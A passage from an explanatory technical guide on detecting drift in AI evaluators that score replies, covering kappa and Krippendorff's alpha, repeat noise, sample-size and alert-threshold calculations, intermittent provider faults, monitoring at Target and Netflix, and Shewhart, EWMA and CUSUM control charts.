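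Raw agreement between old and new verdicts can look high by luck. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two raters who used it at random that often would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

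Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the table, the verdicts agree on four of six cases, or 0.67. Each run passes two thirds of the cases, so chance agreement is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56, and kappa is 0.11 / 0.44 = 0.25. The correction can also be large on real data. When Norman and colleagues compared 21 evaluators with human labels on a well-known set of chatbot conversations, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every evaluator.

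Kappa doesn't show whether the evaluator has become harsher or more lenient, and it is unstable when one verdict is rare. If 48 of 50 cases pass at first and one of the two failures later becomes a pass, kappa falls from 1 to 0.66.

Correlation, a possible fifth measure, can't detect a uniform severity shift, because subtracting ten points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, evaluators' average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, while their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

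### Repeat noise

Repeat noise is the variation between scores when the same evaluator scores the same case again. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures the share of replies that receive exactly the same score three times. Other researchers use Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also works for more than two runs and for numeric scores. By convention, an alpha of 0.8 or more is considered good.

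By that standard, many evaluators' verdicts vary too much between runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each. When the models judged whether summaries were factually consistent, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose between two chatbots' conversations, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen 3, the steadiest, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

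Those models chose their words with some randomness. How much a temperature of 0 helps depends on the model. Yagubyan found that the share of repeated verdicts that differed from the most common one fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini when the temperature went from 1 to 0, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures probably overstate how much verdicts vary when the same prompt is repeated, because Yagubyan also randomised which answer came first, and GPT-4o-mini favoured the first one.

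Newer models vary as well. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) repeated the grading of Thai bar exam answers three times at temperature 0. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. With only 15 graded items per model, the exact values are uncertain, but a company can't rely on a noise figure from someone else's evaluator.

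If the live evaluator uses temperature 0.7, it is better to run the sentinel cases at 0.7 and average more calls than to run them at 0. A check at temperature 0 would monitor a different configuration from the one in use, and would miss an accidental change to the live temperature. Its average would probably be about right, though. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the randomness at 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model, but moved no evaluator's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

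Whether the live evaluator should use temperature 0 is a separate question. Haldar and Hockenmaier offer only weak evidence for their claim that turning randomness off reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs of the same model. Taking the majority verdict of three runs had a clearer benefit, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

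Noise is concentrated in close decisions. When Yorke repeated the unchanged run at temperature 0, the outcome changed on 43.4% of prompts that had been tied and on about 5% of those with a clear winner. Noise also depended on the answer format. Outcomes changed on 18% to 21% of prompts when GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, but on 2% to 7% when it gave the verdict alone.

Without a measure of ordinary noise, it is easy to mistake that noise for drift. Yorke also ran GPT-4.1 in May and again in August under a model name that didn't fix the version. About 19% of outcomes differed between the two runs, no more than the 21% that differed between same-day repeats of a fixed version.

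An evaluator with low noise can still judge badly. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable model that Norman and colleagues tested, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself but strongly favoured answers in one position regardless of their content.

### How precise the average is

Suppose one day's 50 differences from baseline have a mean of −1.8 points and a standard deviation of 8. The standard error of the mean is 8 / √50, or 1.13 points. The average has fallen by 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A fall of 4 points would be 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance. The best alert threshold between these two depends on how many false alarms the company will accept.

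A standard deviation of 8 is realistic. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared successive model versions on the same essays and found score differences with standard deviations of 47 to 104 points out of 1,000, or 4.7 to 10.4 on a 100-point scale.

Subtracting the scores case by case makes the check much more sensitive. The scores themselves might have a standard deviation of 20, because the set deliberately mixes good and bad replies. If the company treated the two runs as unrelated batches of replies, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be √(20²/50 + 20²/50) = 4 points instead of 1.13.

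Making more calls per case also helps, but it reduces only repeat noise. If all the variation in the differences were repeat noise, making four calls per case instead of one, in both the baseline and the new run, would halve the standard deviation to 4 and the standard error to 0.57. After a real change, some variation usually remains because the evaluator's scores will have moved more on some cases than on others. The baseline should get more calls than a daily run because any error in it affects every later comparison. If the baseline scores were a point too high by chance, every later run would look a point too harsh.

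The 1.13 figure assumes that each case's noise is independent of the others', but cases scored in the same run may share some of it, for instance if they all go to the same servers in the same hour. If this shared noise moves the whole set up or down with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average has a standard deviation of √(1.13² + 1.5²) = 1.88 from run to run. Using 500 cases instead of 50 would reduce that only to 1.54, because the shared noise doesn't average out within a run.

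The company can't calculate shared noise from a single run, so it has to run the whole set repeatedly, perhaps 20 times over several weeks in which nobody changes the evaluator, and calculate the standard deviation of the 20 averages. If it is close to 1.1, the cases are roughly independent. If it is 1.9, the company should base its limits on 1.9. The runs need to be on different days. Yorke completed all 17 main runs in a single day, which is good for measuring repeat noise but can't show day-to-day variation in scores.

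The average score change describes only the reference cases, however precisely it is measured. If the evaluator starts scoring billing disputes 10 points lower and scores other cases as before, the average falls by 5 points on a reference set that is half disputes, but by 4 points on live traffic that is 40% disputes. The company can correct for this by weighting each topic by its share of live traffic, but only if the disputes in the reference set resemble the live ones.

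These two kinds of uncertainty differed greatly in Ayyagari's results. The main evaluator's top models stayed the same in every rerun. But after accounting for how the results might change with different benchmark prompts, Ayyagari found that 4 to 6 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Faults that come and go

Provider faults often affect only some calls, whereas the examples so far have assumed that a change affects every call. In August and September 2025, for example, Anthropic had three overlapping bugs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration corrupted output on one of the three types of hardware Anthropic uses, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5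 for almost two weeks. The symptoms and their frequency differed between platforms.

According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one fault began on 5 August, affected only a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests, and became more common from 29 August. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

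Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and it reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
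- On 16 April an added instruction to keep answers short made the model worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic's tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. The short-answer instruction passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. The idle-session bug was especially hard to find because an unrelated change hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. A sentinel check that always starts a fresh session would also have missed it.

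Both episodes concern the quality of ordinary answers, so neither is direct evidence about evaluators. The 2026 changes also didn't affect companies that called the models directly. But an evaluator built on a hosted model uses the same servers as chatbots do, so the kind of serving fault that occurred in 2025 could affect it too.

Such faults are hard to detect from the average. If a fault takes 20 points off 5% of calls, the set's mean falls by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, which is less than one standard error in the 50-case example. A customer might still have a good answer withdrawn because its score was wrongly lowered by 20 points.

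Large individual drops are more informative. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, about 0.3 cases per run would fall by more than 20 points by chance, compared with about 1.5 when the fault is present. A single drop is weak evidence, but over ten runs the company would see about 15 instead of 3. Real noise may produce more extreme values than a bell curve, so the company should use the baseline runs to measure how many large drops normally occur. It should also keep the score from every call, because if one of four calls loses 20 points, the case's average falls by only 5.

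A run at midnight will miss a fault that occurs only at busy hours, however many cases the run includes. The company could send ten cases at each of five times of day and rotate them so that every case eventually runs in every slot. If live traffic goes through two regions or sometimes falls back on a second provider, the company should send the sentinel cases through those routes in similar proportions and log which route each call took.

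When the score on one case drops sharply, someone should read the raw answer, check whether the parser extracted the right number, and rerun the case several times by the same route. If the reruns look normal, the original score should stay in the record, because overwriting it would erase the only trace of an intermittent fault.

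## What an alert threshold means and how many cases it needs

Each weekday, the support company's sentinel run produces an average deviation from baseline across 50 cases. The company has to decide how large that deviation must be before someone investigates. It could base the alert threshold on any of three quantities:

- A tolerance is the largest error that the people who use the scores can accept.
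- A statistical limit is a deviation that noise alone rarely exceeds.
- A human band is the range within which qualified human raters differ from one another.

A tolerance depends on what people do with the scores. Suppose live scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 82 and a standard deviation of 15, and the pass mark is 70. About 21% of replies fail. If the evaluator becomes 3 points harsher, about 27% fail, which is about 25 more failures in a week of 400 replies. A one-point shift adds about 8 failures. If the staff who rewrite failed replies can handle at most about 25 more a week, the tolerance is 3 points. With real data, the company can subtract 1, 2 or 3 points from last month's stored scores and count how many verdicts change, instead of assuming a bell curve.

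Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) used a more elaborate version of this approach in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. They deliberately degraded the automated scores on one writing question in an English test, for instance by shifting the mean, and recalculated the students' final scores to see how much they changed.

Many testing programmes adopt an existing tolerance instead. Casabianca and colleagues list three common rules of thumb for automated scoring: agreement with human raters of at least 0.70, a drop of less than 0.10 from the agreement between two humans, and a difference in means of less than 0.15 standard deviations. These rules can miss serious problems. Automated scores for one question easily met the limits for agreement (0.86) and difference in means (0.01), but did badly on a measure of how well they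 predicted the average human rating. The limit on the difference in means also varies with the mix of material. It allows 3 points on a sentinel set with a standard deviation of 20, but only 2.25 on live replies with a standard deviation of 15.

A human band shows whether an evaluator is about as reliable as people, not whether it has changed. If the experts' averages differ by up to 5 points in either direction, the evaluator could go from 4 points too lenient to 4 points too harsh without leaving the band. The band for an average can be much narrower than the band for a single case. Raters often disagree widely about individual cases, but on the English essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range. The AI evaluators' averages on the same essays were spread over 15% to 33% of the range.

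### Detectable is not the same as harmful

With 5,000 sentinel cases instead of 50, the standard error would be 0.11 points, so a half-point shift would be more than four standard errors. The company would almost certainly detect the shift, even though it would add only about four failed replies a week.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a far more sensitive check. It sends a hosted model the letter "x", asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and records the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible token. In tests on five small open models, the check could detect a single step of further training on one example. Few companies would care about a change that small in their evaluator. One change it flagged in a commercial service altered only the tokens' text, not their probabilities,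 and probably came from a superficial software update.

To filter out small shifts, Chauvin and colleagues report a change only if the measured difference is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeds a fixed minimum size.

Some harmful changes are hard to detect. The intermittent fault described earlier lowered the score by 20 points on 5% of calls. This could cause good replies to be withdrawn, but it lowered the average score by less than one standard error.

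The alert threshold has to be lower than the smallest shift that the company wants to catch reliably. If the threshold and the tolerance are both 3 points and the evaluator becomes exactly 3 points harsher, noise will put the measured average shift below the threshold about half the time, however many cases there are. The set also has to be large enough that noise alone rarely reaches the threshold.

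### False alarms and power with 50 cases

If the evaluator hasn't changed and the noise follows a bell curve, the average deviation is more than three standard errors from zero in 0.27% of runs. With 50 cases and a standard error of 1.13 points, a limit of three standard errors is 3.4 points. Over 90 daily runs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9973⁹⁰, or about 22%. A limit of two standard errors (2.3 points) gives a false alarm in 4.55% of runs, and the chance of at least one in 90 runs is about 98%.

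These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the company knows the standard error. If it estimates the standard deviation from a single day's 50 differences, the false-alert rate rises from 0.27% to about 0.4%. Noise that affects a whole run raises the rate more. In the earlier example of shared noise, the run averages had a standard deviation of 1.88 points. A limit of 3.4 points is only 1.8 times that, so noise alone exceeds it in 7% of runs.

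Now suppose that the evaluator becomes 3 points harsher. The daily averages scatter around −3 instead of 0, and the company gets an alert only when one falls below −3.4. That happens in about 36% of runs, so the power is 36%. Most single runs will miss this shift, although it adds 25 failed replies a week. Lowering the limit to two standard errors raises the power to 74% but also causes many more false alarms.

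An alert is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the evaluator has changed. Teaching notes from Auburn University describe the same principle for factory control charts, which plot a statistic over time with limits based on its normal variation. When a point falls outside the limits, staff look for a cause. If they find none, they treat it as a false alarm and keep the point on the chart. Deleting such points would make the normal variation look smaller than it is, so later limits would be too tight.

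The absence of an alert is weak evidence that the evaluator is stable. In the earlier example, the average deviation on one day was −1.8, well inside the limit. But the 95% confidence interval for the true shift runs from −4.0 to +0.4, which includes both no change and a change larger than the tolerance. To conclude that the evaluator is stable enough, the company would need an interval that lies entirely between −3 and +3.

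*JudgeSense* (2026) measures how sensitive evaluators are to the wording of their prompts. An earlier version gave misplaced reassurance when it tested three evaluators from one vendor and reported that wording had no effect on judgements of factual accuracy. With 24 evaluators, only four of the results were small enough to count as unimportant under the study's own standard. On three of the four tasks, about half of the individual comparisons were too small to detect an effect of the size they reported.

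### The sample-size formula

The company can calculate how many cases it needs from four numbers:

- σ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences.
- δ is the shift it wants to catch.
- k is the alert limit in standard errors.
- z depends on the desired power, and is 0.84 for 80%.

With n cases, the standard error is σ/√n and the alert limit is kσ/√n. After a shift of δ, the daily averages scatter around δ. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. For 80% power, the limit therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors below δ:

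δ = kσ/√n + 0.84σ/√n

Solving for n gives:

n = ((k + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

With k = 3, σ = 8 and δ = 3, the required number of cases is (3.84 × 8 / 3)², or about 105. The alert limit is then 2.3 points, which is below the 3-point tolerance.

| Shift to catch with 80% power | Cases at a 2-standard-error limit | Cases at a 3-standard-error limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 21 | 38 |
| 3 points | 58 | 105 |
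| 2 points | 130 | 237 |
| 1 point | 517 | 945 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many cases. Increasing the power to 90% means replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which raises the number of cases needed from 105 to 131.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses the same formula to compare two models on the same prompts, with k = 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate. When Kotawala resampled data from three real comparisons, the recommended number of prompts gave a power of 0.80, plus or minus 0.03. The σ in the formula has to describe the paired differences. People who adapt a calculator meant for separate samples can end up with half the prompts they need. In one example comparing accuracies of 65% and 60%, this mistake gives 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

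Using σ = 8 throughout is a simplification. An unchanged evaluator's differences come only from repeat noise, while a changed evaluator also moves some cases more than others. If repeated runs show a standard deviation of 5 when nothing has changed, the company can use 5 to set the limit and keep 8 for the scatter after a change. The required number of cases is then ((3 × 5 + 0.84 × 8) / 3)², or about 53, roughly half the number needed when σ = 8 is used for both.

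Adding cases doesn't reduce shared noise. With the 1.5 points of shared noise from the earlier example, a three-standard-error limit can't go below 4.5 points, and the power to detect a 3-point shift stays below about 16% even with a million cases. The company would have to find the source of the noise or combine results from several days.

Similar cases cause a related problem because their scores tend to move together. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with questions from 14 subjects. If the questions were independent, the benchmark would be too small to resolve four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models. After allowing for similarities within subjects, the number of gaps it could not resolve rose to six.

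### Pass and fail verdicts need more cases

A company that stores only verdicts can count how many flip in each direction. If nothing has changed, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so five flips would all go the same way 2 × (½)⁵ = 6.25% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore needs at least six flips in one direction if none go the other way. For the stricter 0.27% rate, it needs ten, which is a fifth of a 50-case set.

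*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents, applied the 5% version of this test to benchmarks of 60 tasks each. If a method fixed 5% of the tasks, the test would detect the improvement only about 7.9% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 157 tasks.

That calculation assumes that no verdicts flip by chance, but with real evaluators some do. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives an example in which 5% of an evaluator's verdicts change when it judges the same material again. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, detecting an increase in that flip rate to 10% takes 185 cases, and detecting an increase to 8% takes 477. The study describes these figures as conservative, but a company with only 50 cases would still do better to store numeric scores.

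### The essay-scoring audit

*LLM Judges as Raters* is the most direct test of whether a small fixed set can detect changes in an evaluator. The study covered 12 evaluators from four providers and 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were in English. Each evaluator scored every essay at least three times, except one that became unavailable before it could score the English essays. The Portuguese essays provided five comparisons between an older and a newer model.

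| Change of model | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | Unclear |

To see how large a shift chance could produce, the study repeatedly flipped the signs of the essay-by-essay differences at random, each time recording the largest average shift among the five comparisons. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of these maximums. The study had predicted a change in severity but not in agreement with human scores, yet agreement also changed in at least four of the five comparisons.

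The study then tested how many essays were needed to detect these shifts. In each trial, it drew a random set of essays, averaged three scores per essay from each version, and applied a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%, and comparing a version with itself gave actual rates of 4% to 6%. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, needed about 100 essays, at which point the test detected it 99% of the time.

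The formula above gives similar results. With a standard deviation of 47 points, the low end of the earlier range (47 to 104), detecting a 19-point shift with 80% power takes (2.8 × 47 / 19)², or about 48 essays. So 100 essays is more than enough for the smallest shift if that pair was among the less noisy ones, as its 99% power suggests.

A test based on agreement with human scores was less efficient. It detected the 133-point shift 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% of the time with 50.

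The 20-essay result applies best to a single check after a known model change. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a daily check would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 90 runs. With an alert limit of three standard errors, 20 essays have 80% power only against shifts of about 40 points for the least noisy pair and 89 for the noisiest. The false-alarm test also used repeated scores from the same round of data collection, so it probably included little of the day-to-day variation that a scheduled check would face. The study added the monitoring test after registering its plan and labels it exploratory.

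Every evaluator rescored the same 12 essays during data collection as canaries, and a change in the pattern of their scores would have stopped the collection. The canaries detected the withdrawal of Sonnet 4 but no silent change in scoring. Any monitoring would detect a refused request, so the incident gives little evidence of whether 12 essays can reveal a subtle shift. If the canary scores vary as much as those in the version comparisons, 12 essays have 80% power only against shifts of about 38 to 84 points, even with a 5% false-alarm rate.

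### Warning and action levels

A company can match its response to the size of the deviation. It could set a warning level at two standard errors, which automatically triggers a second run, and an action level at three, which sends the problem to a person.

Requiring a second run to confirm the first reduces false alarms. If the runs are independent and nothing has changed, both exceed two standard errors on the same side only about 0.1% of the time. With 50 cases, both do so about 55% of the time after a 3-point shift. A single run with a three-standard-error limit would give more false alarms and detect the same shift only 36% of the time. The company needs the second run on about one day in 22. The advantage would be smaller if both runs shared noise, such as an error in the baseline or a busy hour at the provider.

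Medical laboratories have long used two alert thresholds. In *Westgard Rules*, Westgard describes a system in which staff inspect the data with stricter rules if a control result is more than two standard deviations from the mean, and reject the batch if it is more than three away. The WHO tells staff in its training material to stop testing after a rejection, correct the cause and then repeat the patients' tests. But Westgard QC's *What we get wrong about Westgard Rules* now advises against using two standard deviations even as a warning, because modern laboratories run so many tests that the false warnings become unmanageable. A company with 20 evaluators would similarly get more than 200 false warnings a year, which is tolerable if software handles the reruns but not if a person has to read every warning.

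At the US retailer Target, an AI evaluator scores product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. The monitoring system described in *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares each run with the past week's average. A drop of 1.5 points triggers a warning, and a drop of 2.5 triggers a critical alert. The system also tracks the share of recommendations with very low scores, with warning and critical levels at increases of 15 and 25 percentage points. A rise of 2 points in the average triggers an alert too, because a sudden improvement is more likely to be a data fault than a real gain. To catch gradual changes, a separate check compares the past week with the past 30 days and warns of a gap of 1 point.

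The operators chose these levels by judgement, and Nesen and colleagues have not yet measured how often the levels cause false alarms or how quickly they detect changes. The limits look wide for detecting a new evaluator version. The largest shift in the essay audit was 13% of the scale, or about 1.2 points on Target's scale, which is too small to trigger the 1.5-point warning. The slower check could also miss it, because its 30-day window seems to include the latest week. The gap would therefore peak at about 0.9 points, then shrink as new scores filled the window. The check on very low scores might still detect the change. Limits for a fixed sentinel set can be tighter than Target's because they don't have to allow for variation in live recommendations.

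### Several metrics at once

Each extra metric raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the company tracks ten independent metrics, such as the overall average, the number of flips and the average for each topic, and sets each limit at three standard errors. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 2.7% per run and about 91% over 90 runs. Westgard, in *QC*, gives similar figures for laboratories with limits of two standard deviations. About 5% of sound batches fail with one control sample, 9% with two, 14% with three and 18% with four.

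The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of metrics. For ten metrics and an overall rate of 0.27%, each metric gets 0.027%, or a limit of 3.64 standard errors. By the sample-size formula, catching a 3-point shift then takes 143 cases instead of 105. The correction is stricter than necessary when metrics overlap, as an overall average and its topic averages do. It also doesn't account for repeated checks over time. *Who Drifted* handles those with tests that remain valid however often the metrics are checked.

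Separate limits for each topic reliably catch only larger shifts because each topic has fewer cases. With ten billing cases, the standard error is 2.5 points and a three-standard-error limit is 7.6. A billing shift would have to reach about 9.7 points for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It is better to choose a few important groups in advance and give each enough cases than to split 50 cases ten ways.

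### When misses and false alarms cost different amounts

How strict the limit should be depends partly on how often evaluators really change. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. Of the providers they asked, two did not reply and two would not share details. The rate is only a rough guide for evaluators, because many of these changes may not affect scores and the rate excludes the company's own edits to prompts and parsers.

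Suppose 3-point shifts happen 0.86 times a year and the company makes 250 runs a year with 50 cases each. With a limit of three standard errors, there are about 0.7 false alarms a year, and a lasting shift triggers an alert after 2.7 runs on average (the average run length, in control-chart terms). A limit of two standard errors shortens that average to 1.3 runs but raises false alarms to about 11 a year, so about 93% of alerts are false.

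The lower limit therefore prevents about 1.2 days of undetected drift a year but adds nearly 11 investigations. It is worthwhile only if avoiding one day of undetected drift justifies more than about nine investigations. That could be true for an evaluator that screens replies to suicidal students, but it is unlikely for one that scores the tone of customer emails. The calculation is different for a fault that lasts a single day, because the company has only one chance to catch it.

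False alarms also make people slower to respond to later alerts. Westgard compares this to fire alarms, which people take less seriously after a few false ones. At Target, Nesen and colleagues deployed a prompt that flagged 20% of recommendations in a test set instead of the original prompt's 24%, partly to limit alert fatigue and help reviewers keep up. The new prompt caught 58% of the bad recommendations, compared with 75% for the original. Its flags were more precise on the busiest type of recommendation but less precise overall.

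Adding cases can reduce both kinds of error. The essay audit's 110,571 calls cost about $460, so 105 cases with three calls each would cost about $1.30 per run. A run would cost more with an evaluator that writes long justifications, but probably still much less than an investigation.

The upper and lower limits can differ. If a lenient evaluator lets bad replies reach customers while a harsh one only creates extra work, the company could investigate a rise in the average score at two standard errors but a fall only at three. The average is the wrong measure for severe failures. A company that can't accept a single missed disclosure of self-harm should investigate every such miss.

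### Netflix's human band

Netflix uses human raters to set its alert threshold. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators, one for each of three essential criteria, that check short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. Each week, the company samples about 300 fresh explanations, with fixed shares for those it served immediately, served after revision or dropped, and gives extra weight to newer titles. At least three people rate each explanation, and their majority verdict becomes the reference.

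Netflix then scores both the evaluator and each rater against the majority. It measures how many bad explanations they reject, how many good ones they pass, and how often they reject bad ones for the right reason. It raises an alert if the evaluator falls more than two standard deviations below the raters' mean on any measure. It applies this rule to the whole sample and separately to new titles.

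The alert band widens when the raters disagree more, as they do in a week of ambiguous explanations, so hard cases alone don't trigger an alert. But careless raters would also widen the band, which could hide a real decline in the evaluator's performance.

With only three raters, the standard deviation is very unstable. Suppose the raters score 88, 90 and 92 one week, which gives a standard deviation of 2 and a limit of 86. If they score 84, 90 and 96 the next week, the standard deviation is 6 and the limit drops to 78. An evaluator at 80 would trigger an alert in the first week but not the second, although the raters' mean is 90 in both. If the raters' scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from three raters can easily be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.9 times the true value.

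Suppose the alert limit is two standard deviations below the raters' mean. If the mean and standard deviation were known, an evaluator exactly as good as a typical rater would trigger a false alarm 2.3% of the time. When both are estimated from only three raters, the false alarm rate rises to about 11%.

The rule also favours the raters, because each of them helps to form the majority verdict. Suppose three raters and the evaluator are each right 90% of the time, independently. Each rater agrees with the majority 91% of the time, but the evaluator agrees with it only 87.8% of the time. If all four are right only 80% of the time, the figures are 84% and 73.8%. The gap grows from about 3 points to 10 as the cases become harder, which partly offsets the wider band. A fairer method would compare the evaluator and each rater with a verdict formed by other people.

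No alert fired during the five-week trial. With three evaluators, three measures and two groups of titles, Netflix made 18 comparisons a week, or about 90 in total. If there were three raters and the evaluators were only as good as a typical rater, about ten alerts would have been likely. The evaluators may have agreed with the majority better than most raters did, or the raters may have disagreed enough to make the bands very wide. Kong and colleagues do not report the widths. Either way, the trial can't show whether the rule would catch an evaluator that had got worse.

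The people who read the weekly samples found problems that the measures missed. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultures. Others met every essential criterion but were confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix revises its guidelines and retunes the evaluator, even if every measure is within the band.

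## Control charts for scores over time

An alert threshold applies to each check separately, so a small, lasting shift can stay below it for weeks. A control chart shows the checks in order, and some types add up weak evidence from many of them. The support company can chart its sentinel results this way, as well as its live scores, which require no extra scoring because the evaluator already produces them.

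Control charts come from the telephone industry. In 1924 the physicist Walter Shewhart began studying inspection records from a factory run by Western Electric, AT&T's equipment maker. According to Lawson's textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background* (2021), Shewhart reasoned that nobody can repeat an action exactly, so some variation is inevitable. Ordinary variation comes from many small causes that are always present, while an assignable cause is an unusual disruption that someone can find and remove. The limits on the chart mark the range that ordinary variation usually stays within.

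Lawson's chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* gives the example of an eleven-year-old who recorded when the school bus arrived on 26 mornings. The average arrival time was about 8:19, and the limits, three standard deviations either side, were roughly 8:10 and 8:27. The bus arrived after the upper limit twice, once when its door opener was broken and once when it had a new driver. Traffic and boarding times were enough to explain the variation on the other mornings.

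Charting has two phases. In Phase I, the company sets the limits from past data. It plots at least 25 days of scores, looks for a cause behind every point outside the limits, removes the points whose cause it has found and can prevent, and recalculates the limits. In Phase II, it keeps the limits fixed and plots each new day's scores against them.

In one of Lawson's examples, four of 25 batches of electrical coils fell outside the limits. Staff traced three to a new supplier, an overheated oven and a wrong tool, but found no cause for the fourth. Lawson would remove that batch too, but keeping it is safer, as the Auburn teaching notes advise.

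### Charting the daily average

Suppose the support company has grown, and its evaluator now scores 500 live replies a day. During Phase I the scores averaged 82, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of a daily average is 20 / √500, or 0.89 points. The limits of a Shewhart chart are:

centre ± 3 × standard deviation / √n

In this example, the control limits are 82 ± 2.7, or 79.3 and 84.7. A daily average of 80.3 is 1.9 standard errors below the centre but within the limits, so nobody has to investigate. On a day with only 125 replies, the standard error doubles and the limits widen to 82 ± 5.4.

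A Shewhart chart with only these limits tests each day's result on its own. Two other charts also use earlier results. *Memory type Max-EWMA control chart for the Weibull process* credits the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to Page and the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart to Roberts. For both, let z be the day's deviation from the centre in standard errors.

The moving average mixes today's deviation with all the earlier ones and gives the older ones less and less weight:

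E today = λ × z + (1 − λ) × E yesterday

A common choice for λ is 0.2. The limits are ±L × √(λ / (2 − λ)), which comes to ±0.98 with L = 2.938. They are slightly narrower in the first few days.

The CUSUM keeps two running totals, one for high scores and one for low scores. The total for low scores is:

C today = the larger of 0 and (C yesterday − z − k)

The allowance k, usually 0.5, brings each total back towards zero while the scores are normal. The chart signals when either total exceeds a limit h, usually 5. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that k should be half the shift the company wants to detect. A k of 0.5 is therefore best for a shift of one standard error.

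The table below shows a week in which the scores have fallen by about a point. Both charts start at zero.

| Day | Average score | z | EWMA | CUSUM for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.1 | −1.0 | −0.20 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 80.3 | −1.9 | −0.54 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 81.6 | −0.4 | −0.51 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 80.5 | −1.7 | −0.75 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 80.9 | −1.2 | −0.84 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 81.3 | −0.8 | −0.83 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 80.1 | −2.1 | −1.09 | 5.6 |

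For example, on day 2 the moving average is 0.2 × (−1.9) + 0.8 × (−0.20) = −0.54, and the CUSUM is 0.5 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.9. No day's value comes close to the Shewhart limit of 79.3, but the moving average and the CUSUM both signal on day 7.

The CUSUM also gives a rough date and size for the change. It has been above zero for seven days, so the shift probably began about a week ago. Lawson's chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* estimates the new average by dividing the CUSUM by the number of days, adding k, and subtracting the total from the centre. Both k and the CUSUM are in standard errors, so the total is first multiplied by the standard error, which gives 82 − 0.89 × (0.5 + 5.6 / 7) = 80.8.

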